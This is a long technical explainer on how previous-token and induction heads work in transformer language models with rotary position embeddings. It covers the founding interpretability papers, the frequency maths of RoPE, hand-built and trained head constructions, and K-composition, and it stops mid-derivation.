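# Previous-token and induction heads in transformers with rotary position embeddings

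## Background on induction heads and rotary position embeddings

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated text. If a passage contains "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. It depends on a previous-token head, a component in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token just before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained how the two heads work together in a two-layer transformer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported heads with the same behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Both papers came from the AI company Anthropic.

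The circuit depends on word order, which transformers represent in different ways. GPT-2, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, adds a trained vector for each position to its input. Most current open models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, instead rotate the vectors that a head compares, by an angle that grows with position. Su and colleagues proposed this scheme, called rotary position embedding (RoPE), in 2021. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. Whether the 2021 account of induction also holds for rotary models is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires some technical background.

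### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Earlier layers can affect later ones only through the stream. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and usually an MLP, which transforms each position separately. Heads are often 64 or 128 dimensions wide, while the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

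An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position by linear projection from the residual stream. The score of position i for position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, usually divided by the square root of the head's width. A softmax turns position i's scores into weights that sum to one, and a causal mask sets the weights on positions after i to zero. The head then averages the values using these weights and projects the result back into the residual stream at position i.

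Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two parts. The QK circuit, the product of the query and key matrices, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, the product of the output and value matrices, determines what the head writes when it attends there. Experiments can separate the two by freezing a model's attention patterns, which makes each head a linear map.

### The two-head circuit on one example

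Suppose that "Mr" stands at position 10 of a text, "Dursley" at position 11, and "Mr" again at position 60. Suppose also that "Dursley" is a single token. (Real tokenizers tend to break it into pieces, and the circuit then copies it piece by piece.)

| Head | Working at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, earlier layer | 11, "Dursley" | 10, "Mr" | A mark at position 11 that encodes "preceded by Mr" |
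| Induction head, later layer | 60, "Mr" | 11, "Dursley" | A vector at position 60 that raises the score of "Dursley" as next token |

After the previous-token head has run, the residual stream at position 11 carries both the embedding of "Dursley" and a mark recording that the previous token was "Mr". At position 60, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Mr", and its keys from the marks at earlier positions. The query matches the key at position 11, so the head attends to "Dursley", the token after the earlier "Mr". The OV circuit then copies the identity of "Dursley" into the prediction.

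The head would attend to position 11 even if it held a token other than "Dursley", which is why the circuit can repeat sequences unlike anything in the training data. When the context holds no earlier copy of the current token, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the first position and contribute almost nothing. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows the first two instances of "Mrs" and "Potter" follows the third. Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting this "Potter" once induction heads had formed, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

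A single layer cannot do this. A head's score for a pair of positions depends only on the contents of those two positions, and in the first layer position 11 contains "Dursley" but no information about its neighbour. An earlier head has to write that information there. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, in which the later head builds its keys from the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head builds its queries from an earlier head's output. GPT-2 appears to have a variant of the induction circuit that uses Q-composition and passes on a position instead of a token.

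Elhage and colleagues measure K-composition from the weights alone. They multiply the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix, take the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and divide by the norms of the two matrices. They then subtract the value expected for random matrices. A high result means the later head computes its keys from the subspace that the earlier head writes to.

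### Where position enters

Without a position scheme, an attention score depends only on the contents of the two positions. Four ways of handling this are relevant here. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared seven released models that together use three of the four, and most of the table's examples come from those models. The offset Δ is the query position minus the key position, i − j, so the previous token is at Δ = 1.

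| Scheme | Where position enters | Score of position i for position j | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embeddings | Added to the token embedding at the input | qᵢ·kⱼ, computed from a stream that already contains position | GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B, GPT-Neo-1.3B |
| ALiBi | Subtracted from the score | qᵢ·kⱼ − sΔ, with a fixed slope s for each head | BLOOM-1b1 |
| NoPE | Only through the causal mask | qᵢ·kⱼ | Experimental models |
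| RoPE | Rotation of queries and keys inside each head | (Rⁱqᵢ)·(Rʲkⱼ), with R a rotation | Pythia, Llama-3-8B, Gemma 7B |

Unlike the other schemes, learned absolute embeddings put position into the residual stream. This matters for induction because every later head can read the position, match on it or copy it to another token. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, which adds no position embedding to the stream and instead lowers attention scores for more distant tokens. A model with no position encoding (NoPE) still has some access to order, since the causal mask gives each position a different number of tokens to attend to. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a transformer could in principle recover absolute position from the mask alone, but the proof relies on a universal approximation theorem, so it is only weak evidence of what trained models do.

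### The rotation and its frequencies

RoPE works on pairs of dimensions. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) set out the standard form in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* Split a query or key of width d into d/2 pairs, and give pair number m the frequency

gₘ = b^(−2(m−1)/d) radians per token, for m = 1, 2, …, d/2,

where b is the RoPE base. At position i, rotate pair m of the query by the angle i·gₘ. At position j, rotate pair m of the key by j·gₘ. A dot product does not change when both of its vectors turn by the same amount, so only the difference between the angles survives, and that difference is Δ·gₘ. Written out, the score is a sum over pairs:

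score(i, j) = Σₘ ‖qₘ‖ ‖kₘ‖ cos(φₘ + Δ·gₘ).

Here ‖qₘ‖ and ‖kₘ‖ are the lengths of the two-dimensional pieces, and φₘ is the angle by which the query piece leads the key piece before any rotation. The residual stream determines the lengths and φₘ. Position contributes only the extra rotation Δ·gₘ, so absolute position has no effect. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out that position never changes the lengths.

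RoPE adds no position embedding at the input. As *Translution* (2025) sets out step by step, it rotates the queries and keys, while the values are computed directly from the unrotated residual stream. A rotary model's OV circuits are therefore the same kind of object as GPT-2's, and any difference RoPE makes to induction must begin in the QK circuits.

Implementations differ in which dimensions they pair. The notation above suggests pairing neighbouring dimensions, but *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common layout that splits the vector into two halves and pairs each dimension with its counterpart in the other half. The layouts are equivalent up to a reordering of the dimensions, but reading frequencies off a model's weights requires knowing which one the model uses.

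The wavelength of a pair, 2π/gₘ, is the number of tokens it takes to turn once. The formula gives these values for a head of width 128, with the original base of 10,000 and the base of 500,000 that Llama 3 uses:

| Pair (of 64) | Frequency, base 10,000 | Wavelength | Frequency, base 500,000 | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 1 | 6.3 tokens | 1 | 6.3 tokens |
| 2 | 0.87 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 7.7 |
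| 17 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.038 | 167 |
| 33 | 0.01 | 628 | 0.0014 | 4,440 |
| 49 | 0.001 | 6,280 | 0.000053 | 118,000 |
| 64 (slowest) | 0.000115 | 54,400 | 0.0000025 | 2.56 million |

Raising the base slows the rotation of every pair of dimensions except the fastest, which turns 57 degrees from one token to the next at any base. The slowest pair slows the most. Over 8,192 tokens, it turns about 54 degrees at base 10,000 but only just over one degree at base 500,000, so at the larger base its contribution to the attention score hardly depends on position.

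Some models rotate only part of each head. Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, rotates 25% of each head's dimensions, while Llama-3-8B rotates all of them. Pythia-410m has heads 64 dimensions wide, of which 16 form eight rotary pairs and 48 are not rotated. The frequency formula uses 16 instead of the full head width, so each pair turns roughly three times more slowly than the one before, and the slowest has a wavelength of about 19,900 tokens. On the other 48 dimensions, a Pythia head behaves like a NoPE head. A result about induction in Pythia may therefore be weak evidence about Llama, which rotates every dimension at least slightly.

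### How the first models received position

The first induction heads on record, described in 2021, arose in models that, unlike GPT-2, had no position vectors in the residual stream. As the paper's technical appendix explains, Elhage and colleagues added sinusoidal embeddings (fixed waves of different lengths) only immediately before the query and key projections. Their scheme resembles one from *Shortformer* (2020), in which queries and keys come from the stream plus a position vector and values come from the stream alone. Elhage and colleagues note that rotary attention also keeps position vectors out of the residual stream.

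They also explain how a head in such a model can favour a fixed offset. Shifting a sinusoidal embedding by some number of tokens is the same as multiplying it by a rotation matrix, so a QK circuit that contains the right rotation can match each position with the one before it. In RoPE the architecture performs the rotation, and they call the explanation for that case "straightforward".

When a model adds position vectors to the residual stream before the query and key projections, the attention score expands into four terms, one of which depends only on position, whereas RoPE has no such term. RoPE only rotates pairs of coordinates already in the query and key, so a pair with zero length contributes zero to the score at every offset. A rotary head that attends by position alone therefore still needs a source of nonzero query and key vectors.

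### What the 2021 and 2022 papers found

Elhage and colleagues trained transformers without MLPs, with zero, one and two layers and typically 12 heads of width 64 per layer. Most heads in their one-layer model copied tokens crudely, in that they could raise the probability of an earlier token wherever it was a plausible successor to the current one, regardless of what had followed the current token before. The two-layer model copied better. One head in its first layer attended mainly to the previous token, with some weight on the current token and the token two positions back, and several heads in the second layer used its output through K-composition.

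Two tests supported this reading. In the first, on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics of language are no help, the second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The second test examined the weights. Along the path from the previous-token head into the induction head's keys, the combined matrix had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that it matches each token with itself. The OV circuits also had positive eigenvalues, a sign of copying.

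A later correction fixed a bug that had distorted the one diagram showing which heads compose. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows others. Two of the induction heads also compose with a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had described the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, but the model in their own example learned a larger circuit that includes it.

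Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, during the same early period in which the models became much better at using context. They measured that ability as the gap in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4, and then stayed there. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or show this improvement.

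Two interventions support a causal link in small models. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could blend with the key of the token before it, which gives every head the shifted keys that K-composition would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models also made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier. They also removed heads one at a time from trained models and found that almost all of the benefit from context in small models without MLPs came from induction heads. They ran no such ablations on their largest models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most of the benefit in those models is correlational.

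None of these 34 models adds positional information to the residual stream. Tom Lieberum applied the same behavioural criterion to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. This extended the finding to models with learned absolute position embeddings, but not to models with RoPE.

### Scores, and two definitions of an induction head

Researchers usually find these heads with scores computed from a model's activations. Olsson and colleagues define three, each averaged over ten examples:

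- **Previous-token score.** On ordinary text, the average attention weight from each token to the one immediately before it.
- **Prefix-matching score.** On a block of 25 random tokens repeated four times after a start-of-sequence token, the average attention weight from each token to the tokens that came right after its earlier copies.
- **Copying score.** On 25 random tokens, the share of the head's upward push on the predictions that goes to the token it attends to, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

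The paper's appendix describes the target of prefix matching as the token *before* the earlier copy, but by the definition in the main text, the target is the token induction would predict. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to plausible continuations. But because the blocks are always 25 tokens long, the correct targets always lie 24, 49 or 74 tokens back, so a head that attended 24 tokens back regardless of content would also get some credit. Varying the block length removes this ambiguity, which is a useful precaution in models whose position scheme is based on relative distance.

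A head that scores high on both prefix matching and copying is an induction head in the behavioural sense. The narrower, mechanistic sense also requires a specific circuit, in which a previous-token head writes information about the preceding token at each position and a later head reads it through K-composition. *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that readers conflate the two senses and wrongly conclude that the mechanism in large models is known. A head in the 28th layer of a 10-billion-parameter model might pass the random-token test through many different mechanisms. Passing is also weak evidence of what the head does on natural text, where it may use richer patterns and rely on induction only as a fallback.

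In the 2022 paper, for example, one head in the seventh layer of a 40-layer model has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. On parallel sentences in English, French and German, it attends to the word that the translation needs next. The same caution applies to retrieval heads, which copy a needed span from far back in a long text, because researchers also identify them by behaviour.

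Even in tiny models, the mechanistic account is approximate, and it fits previous-token heads better than induction heads. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

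For rotary models, the mechanistic definition raises three questions. The first is how a head builds the previous-token pattern when the residual stream holds no position vectors and the attention score has no purely positional term. The second is whether that head passes on only the identity of the previous token, as in the 2021 account, or something that carries position as well. The third is whether K-composition still works when a rotation that changes with the offset is applied between the query and key matrices. The match between "Mr" at position 60 and the mark at position 11 has to hold at an offset of 49, and also at offsets of 5 or 5,000.

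## How rotation lets a head attend to the previous token

A rotary head can produce a positional pattern if it computes nearly the same query at every position, and nearly the same key at every position, whatever the text is. The lengths ‖qₘ‖ and ‖kₘ‖ and the angle φₘ then hardly vary, so differences in score between positions depend almost entirely on the offset.

### The score as a sum of cosines

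Write Aₘ for the product ‖qₘ‖‖kₘ‖. The score of such a head is

score(Δ) = Σₘ Aₘ cos(gₘΔ + φₘ).

Each rotary pair contributes a wave in Δ. The architecture fixes its frequency gₘ, while training can adjust its height Aₘ and starting angle φₘ. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likens the formula to a Fourier series and uses it to explain what it calls slash-dominant heads, which attend at one fixed offset and so leave a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention weights. A previous-token head is a slash-dominant head with offset Δ = 1.

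A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so pair m peaks at offset 1 if φₘ = −gₘ. In terms of vectors, the key piece is the query piece turned forward by one token's worth of rotation. RoPE turns the query at position i by i·gₘ and the key at position i − 1 by one step less. The key's head start makes up the missing step, and the two pieces line up. The current token's key overshoots the query by gₘ, and the key two tokens back falls short by gₘ. With this choice in every pair, the score becomes

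score(Δ) = Σₘ Aₘ cos(gₘ(Δ − 1)).

Take a head of width 64 with base 10,000, and set every Aₘ to 1. The three fastest pairs have frequencies of 1, about 0.75 and about 0.56 radians per token, and they give these scores:

| Offset Δ | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pairs 1 and 2 | Pairs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| 4 | −0.99 | −0.63 | −1.62 | −1.73 |
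| 7 | 0.96 | −0.21 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| 26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.06 |

The fastest pair, pair 1, makes a poor previous-token head on its own because it completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, so offset 7 scores almost as high as offset 1. Adding pair 2, which is out of step at offset 7, lowers the score there to 0.75 out of 2. But with only these two pairs, offset 26 still scores almost as high as offset 1, because between those offsets pair 1 makes almost exactly four turns and pair 2 almost exactly three. Adding pair 3, which is out of step at offset 26, lowers the score there.

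The slow pairs do little to separate neighbouring tokens. If all 32 pairs have equal height, the score is 32 at offset 1 and 30.92 at offsets 0 and 2. The eight fastest pairs account for 1.07 of that 1.08 difference, and the other 24 together account for about 0.01. Slow pairs do help distinguish the previous token from tokens hundreds of positions away, because they rotate further over that distance.

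### From a peak to a sharp pattern

A highest score is not yet a previous-token head, because the softmax spreads attention over everything that scores nearly as well. If an offset scores G below the peak, it receives e^(−G) times the weight of the previous token. Longer queries and keys multiply all the scores by some factor s, and the ratio becomes e^(−sG). For the two-pair head above, with only offsets 0 to 8 available, the previous token gets 34% of the attention at s = 1, 93% at s = 5 and 99.8% at s = 10. (These are scores after the usual division by the square root of the head's width, here 8.)

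More generally, if there are at most N other positions and each scores at least G below the peak, the previous token's weight is at least 1/(1 + N·e^(−sG)). For N = 8,192, keeping this weight above 99% requires sG ≈ 13.6. The required s grows only with the logarithm of the context length, provided G does not shrink.

The previous token's lead in score over other tokens shrinks when the head uses too few frequencies. If the head uses only pair 1, offset 45 is 44 radians past the peak, which is seven full turns plus 0.018 radians, so its score is 0.99984 of the maximum. Reducing that token's attention weight to a hundredth of the previous token's would take a scale of s ≈ 29,000. With a few more frequencies, a far smaller scale achieves the same separation.

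### One rotary head and one NoPE head

Barbero and colleagues proved that for any nonzero query and any offset r, some key makes r the offset with the most attention. This key is the query with each piece rotated by r·gₘ, which makes all the cosines equal 1 at Δ = r. They cannot all equal 1 at any other offset, because gₘ(Δ − r) would then have to be a multiple of 2π, and RoPE's frequencies are algebraic numbers while π is not. The result holds for exact arithmetic and does not guarantee any particular margin, as the near miss at offset 45 illustrates.

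It also counts against a common explanation of why RoPE works, which is that attention decays with distance. Su and colleagues justified the scheme partly on this basis. Barbero and colleagues point out that such arguments assume that the query and key start out pointing the same way. If they start out misaligned, their score can rise with distance, and the expected score is zero at every distance if they are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian.

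Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any maximum context length N and tolerance ε, a rotary head can make every position up to N except the first place more than 1 − ε of its attention on the previous token. The proof uses constant queries and keys, with the key one step ahead, and increases their norms until the exponentials of all the other scores are negligible. One rotary pair is enough for the proof, though the arithmetic above suggests that using only one would require very large norms in practice. N must be fixed before the norms are chosen, because finite norms bound the scores, and in an unlimited context the growing number of other tokens would eventually dilute the pattern. Barbero and colleagues report that previous-token heads in Gemma 7B closely resemble this construction.

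A single NoPE head, which has no position scheme, cannot do the same. Suppose the input is a start token followed by two copies of a token x. At the third position, the head should attend to the second. But the two copies of x have identical keys whatever the head's parameters are, so they receive equal attention weight, and neither can receive more than half.

The argument applies to heads whose input is bare token embeddings, such as those in the first layer. Deeper in a NoPE model, the two copies of x can differ. A first-layer head that scores all tokens equally gives the start token half its attention at position 2, a third at position 3 and 1/t at position t, so the amount of start-token content it writes depends on the position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes this possibility to the causal mask, following Tsai and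 colleagues (2019). Without the mask, shuffling the input of a NoPE layer would shuffle its output in the same way. The start token also matters, because in a text that repeats one token with no start marker, every average is the same vector and the residual stream is identical at all positions, however many layers the model has.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) proves that a transformer without position encoding (NoPE) can recover absolute position. It then shows that if the first layer writes that position into the residual stream and later layers leave it intact, any later layer can compute attention scores equal to a content term plus a function of relative distance. A second-layer NoPE head could therefore attend to the previous token, with the induction head in a third layer. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism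 in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) proves that a NoPE transformer can implement induction with three layers, one more than the original circuit needs.

Trained NoPE models do learn some information about position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that probes could predict absolute position from the hidden layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and that this information builds up over the first few layers. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* compares attention patterns by matching each layer's heads with the most similar heads in other models. The NoPE patterns were most similar to those of T5, which adds a learned bias for relative distance to each attention score, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary positions.

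Neither finding settles whether deep NoPE models form sharp previous-token heads. Such a head has to separate position t − 1 from t − 2, which takes more than an approximate position. Under the equal-attention scheme above, the start token's weight differs by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. Barbero and colleagues limit their negative result to a head operating in isolation. The result establishes that a first-layer head can build the pattern unaided with RoPE, whereas a head in a model without a position scheme needs help from earlier layers.

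### Where constant queries and keys come from

Token embeddings differ, or the model could not tell words apart, so constant queries and keys need an explanation. Cheng and colleagues offer one for the first layer of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The embeddings lie approximately on a cone, meaning that they all make roughly the same angle with some axis v:

v·x / ‖x‖ = c for every token embedding x.

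Token vectors point in many directions around the axis v, but they share a component along it. Both models rescale each vector to a standard size before attention, which makes the shared component about equally large for every token. A query matrix that responds mainly to v then produces nearly the same query for "Mr" as for "Dursley", and a key matrix can similarly produce nearly the same key for both.

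Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieves the same result more simply, by adding a trained bias vector to each query and key in its attention layers. When the bias is large compared with the part that depends on the token, the query is nearly the same for every token, regardless of where the embeddings lie.

The cosine sum is an approximation for real heads, and its accuracy depends on how much their queries and keys vary from token to token. Cheng and colleagues find that queries and keys in these heads both have low effective rank, but that on average at least one of the two, not necessarily both, is close to a single repeated direction. If the keys were constant and the queries still varied in angle, the peak would move from token to token. The cone finding also concerns token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer only.

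*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for later layers from a 127-million-parameter Llama-architecture model trained on 100 million words of English. The model's two main previous-token heads have queries and keys that are 97–98% constant across tokens, and most of the constant part comes from the MLP in the first layer. That MLP writes a token-dependent vector plus a component that is the same everywhere. When Fittschen and colleagues replaced the MLP's output with its average over positions, the second-layer previous-token head still put all its attention on the previous token. When they set the output to zero, the head's score fell to 0.03.

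Many neurons produce the constant together. Each neuron in this kind of MLP takes two readings of the residual stream, passes the first through a smooth threshold, and multiplies the two. The product is positive on average if the readings are taken along similar directions, and negative if they are taken along opposite ones. Neurons with positive products mostly have output vectors that lean towards one common direction, and those with negative products mostly have output vectors that lean away from it, so both kinds push towards that direction. Of the 2,688 neurons, 2,080 do so.

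A shared direction can still vary in strength, and this creates a problem that the simple cosine sum hides. Suppose the key two tokens back is 1.6 times as strong as the key of the previous token. In the two-pair example, its score rises from 1.27 to about 2.04, which beats the 2 at offset 1. Fittschen and colleagues found a remedy in their trained model and copied it when they wrote previous-token heads into a network by hand:

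- On the eight fastest pairs, the key leads the query by one token's rotation, which puts the peak at offset 1.
- On the twelve slowest pairs, the query and key read the shared direction with opposite signs. These pairs barely turn over short distances, so they subtract nearly the same amount at every nearby offset.

Setting the subtraction equal to the fast pairs' score at offset 2 makes the total positive at offset 1, zero at offset 2 and negative beyond. Making a key stronger multiplies its score but cannot change the sign, so a strong key further back no longer outscores the previous token. If all keys were equally strong, the subtraction would have no effect, because a constant added to every score cancels in the softmax. The two hand-built heads put 97% and 99% of their attention on the previous token, and leaving out the slow-pair term reduced the score to 0.68.

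This gives slow frequencies a role in a positional head that the cosine sum alone would not suggest, but it does not let the head use them to locate the previous token. Tests that remove frequency bands from trained heads also provide evidence about how roles are divided among frequencies.

### Whether training can find the construction

The results so far establish that suitable weights exist, and Fittschen and colleagues could write them by hand. Cheng and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer model, under two assumptions. One is the cone condition. The other is a condition on the frequencies, which says that the cosines of the fast pairs must add up to something close to a pulse:

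The sum Σₘ cos(gₘx) is approximately C₁ + C₂ at x = 0 and approximately C₂ at every other integer x from −N to N, where N is the prompt length.

Here x is the distance from the intended peak, C₁ is the height of the pulse and C₂ is a constant background. The error can be at most L·C₁/N for some constant L. The frequencies of the remaining pairs must shrink at least as fast as 1/N², so these pairs turn by no more than about 1/N radians over the whole prompt.

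Evenly spaced frequencies can satisfy the pulse condition exactly. For an odd number M larger than N, the cosines with frequencies 2π/M, 4π/M and so on, (M − 1)/2 of them in all, add up to (M − 1)/2 at x = 0 and to −1/2 everywhere else in range. This takes roughly one frequency for every two tokens. A real rotary head has perhaps 32 or 64 pairs with geometrically spaced frequencies, which don't produce such a clean pulse. In the width-64 example, the eight fastest pairs form a rounded peak, adding up to 8 at the top, 6.9 one token away and 4.4 two tokens away. A sum of 32 unrelated cosines also typically fluctuates by about an eighth of its maximum, well above a tolerance that shrinks with prompt length unless L is large.

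Cheng and colleagues checked the condition by plotting the sum over the frequencies that contribute most in slash-dominant heads of Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The curves resemble a pulse, which supports the general mechanism, but this resemblance is a looser test than the theorem's inequality.

The training task is regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt alternates inputs and labels (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ...) and ends with an unlabeled input. The inputs come from a fixed set of K mutually perpendicular vectors, and each label is a linear function of its input, with the function redrawn for every prompt. The model can answer by finding an earlier copy of the final input and returning the label that followed it. This is induction with inputs in place of "Mr" and labels in place of "Dursley". A label's embedding does not identify its input, so the first layer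 has to copy that information from the previous position.

Training proceeds in two stages:

1. **First layer.** The first layer's query matrix starts at zero and learns while the second layer stays fixed. By the end, every position puts at least 1 − ε₁ of its attention on the previous one, where ε₁ shrinks as 1/√N.
2. **Second layer.** With the first layer now frozen, the second layer's query matrix learns to attend to labels whose inputs match the final one. The prediction error falls below a tolerance ε₂ that shrinks as N^(−1/4).

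The bound on the number of steps in the first stage grows roughly as K·N·log N, plus a term for the final precision. It shrinks as the pulse gets taller, so a clearer positional signal gives faster learning. The same argument covers other offsets, so if each label came five tokens after its input, the first layer would learn to attend five tokens back. Cheng and colleagues add that once the target's score is far enough above the others, the softmax gives it nearly all the attention, and the exact weights hardly affect the loss.

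The proof assumes much of the structure that a language model would have to learn. Every embedding contains the same vector c in a separate block of coordinates, and the fast frequencies apply only to that block. The first layer's queries and keys can be computed only from c, so its attention depends only on position from the start, and training determines only the offset. Keys, values and the output matrix are fixed during training. The layers have one head each and no MLPs, and each layer adds its output as new coordinates instead of summing it into a shared stream. The second layer compares content using only coordinate pairs that rotate very slowly, so rotation barely affects the matching.

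Within those limits, the theorem shows that gradient descent learns to attend to the previous token, which constructions leave open. This happens even though the loss has no term for the previous token, because the labels are useless without their inputs. The two conditions are sufficient, but the proof does not claim that they are necessary or show that layers trained together on text would learn in the same way.

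### Absolute and relative positions beyond the training length

A rotary head with constant queries and keys computes the same score for a given offset at every position, so if it learns to score the previous token highest at position 20, it also does so at position 2,000. With absolute embeddings, a model has to learn separately that position 19 precedes 20 and that 1,999 precedes 2,000. Wang and Sato analyse how much this difference matters in a two-layer transformer.

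The text comes from a bigram model, in which each token depends on the one before it, except that within a sequence the same output token always follows a given trigger token. When the trigger reappears, induction predicts the output. The analysis treats the transformer's matrices as associative memories, which are sums of terms that each link one vector to another, and follows each matrix through a single gradient step from zero.

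For absolute positions, Wang and Sato take over a theorem by Bietti and colleagues. After training, the strength of the link from position t to position t − 1 is proportional to

(1/t) · [P(first trigger at t − 1) · (1 − 1/t) + a term of order 1/V],

where V is the vocabulary size. The factor 1/t arises because an untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over t tokens, so each contributes less late in the text. The probability appears because the link for t learns mainly from sequences in which the trigger happens to fall at t − 1. Late positions therefore get weak links.

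For relative positions, Wang and Sato prove that one link, between a token and the label "one back", collects contributions from all positions in the training text. Its strength does not depend on where the head later uses it. They tested the contrast by training both models on sequences of 128 tokens and evaluating them on sequences of 256:

| Model | Previous-token attention, up to 128 | Up to 256 | Accuracy, up to 128 | Up to 256 |
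|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Relative positions | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Some of the gap is expected, since the absolute model wasn't trained on positions past 128. But when a second experiment used sequences of 256 tokens for training too, the absolute model still failed to learn most of the links beyond position 128, while the relative model stored over 90% of the links it needed. The absolute model's weakness is therefore partly in learning the links, not only in extrapolating to new positions.

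The theorem uses a different relative scheme from RoPE, one that adds a vector for each offset to the key and computes the query from the current token alone. The model therefore has to learn a separate link to the previous position for each token in the vocabulary. Wang and Sato note that the mechanism fails for tokens absent from training, although absolute positions would still work for them. A rotary head that uses a direction common to all tokens should avoid this weakness, as long as the unfamiliar token shares that direction. The benefit of pooling does carry over from the theorem to RoPE, because one set of weights serves every position and is trained on all of them.

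Even with pooling, a rotary model as a whole can still fail on longer texts. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models of about a billion parameters on code with a context of 1,024 tokens, using RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE. All three predicted about equally well at the training length. On longer inputs, the rotary model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose sharply, while the other two continued to predict well up to almost twice the training length. The score at offset 1 is the same in a longer text, but the softmax also includes offsets that were absent from training, and other heads depend on far more than the previous token.

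## What the previous-token head writes and how the induction head reads it

RoPE rotates a head's queries and keys but not its values. Rotation therefore affects where the previous-token head attends, and has no effect on what it copies from there. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j and W_OV for the head's OV matrix. If the head puts all its attention on the previous token, it adds this vector to the stream at position j:

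W_OV xⱼ₋₁

In the first layer, xⱼ₋₁ is just a token embedding, so at "Dursley" the head writes a transformed copy of the embedding of "Mr". This copy doesn't include the fact that it came from position 10. In a deeper layer, xⱼ₋₁ also contains whatever earlier layers have added, which can include some information about position.

### Token identity is enough

The previous-token head passes on the earlier token's identity, even in models with absolute position embeddings. K-composition therefore doesn't need the head to pass on a position, and a rotary model doesn't have to find a substitute for one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the circuit in a two-layer model whose stream starts as a token embedding plus a position embedding. The previous-token head forms its query and keys from position embeddings, which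 match when one position directly precedes the other. This is the circuit's only use of position. The head then writes the earlier position's *token* embedding.

The small rotary model that Fittschen and colleagues analysed shows the same division of labour. Three heads in its first layer attend mostly to their own position and write a copy of the current token, as a vector about 32 times as long as the original embedding. When Fittschen and colleagues set the first layer's attention output to zero, the main previous-token head still put all its attention on the previous token, but the score of an induction head in the sixth layer fell from 0.70 to 0.22, probably because the previous-token head had little token identity to pass on. They also traced 88% of that induction head's key to the model's two main previous-token heads. Setting both to zero reduced the induction head's score to 0.01.

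Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialised model. The first-layer heads copy each token into one 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and the previous-token heads copy the token before it into another. Each induction head forms its query from the first subspace and its key from the second. They left out the component that all tokens share, because it would match every query with every key. On a block of 128 random tokens that appears twice, the four hand-built induction heads put between 74% and 81% of their attention on the correct token before any training. Token identity is therefore enough for K-composition with rotary embeddings, at least at the distance of 127 tokens tested here.

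### A different matrix at every offset

The induction head still has to compare its query with that mark, and here rotation does intervene. Write W_Q and W_K for the induction head's query and key matrices. The mark at position j contributes the following to the score of position i for position j:

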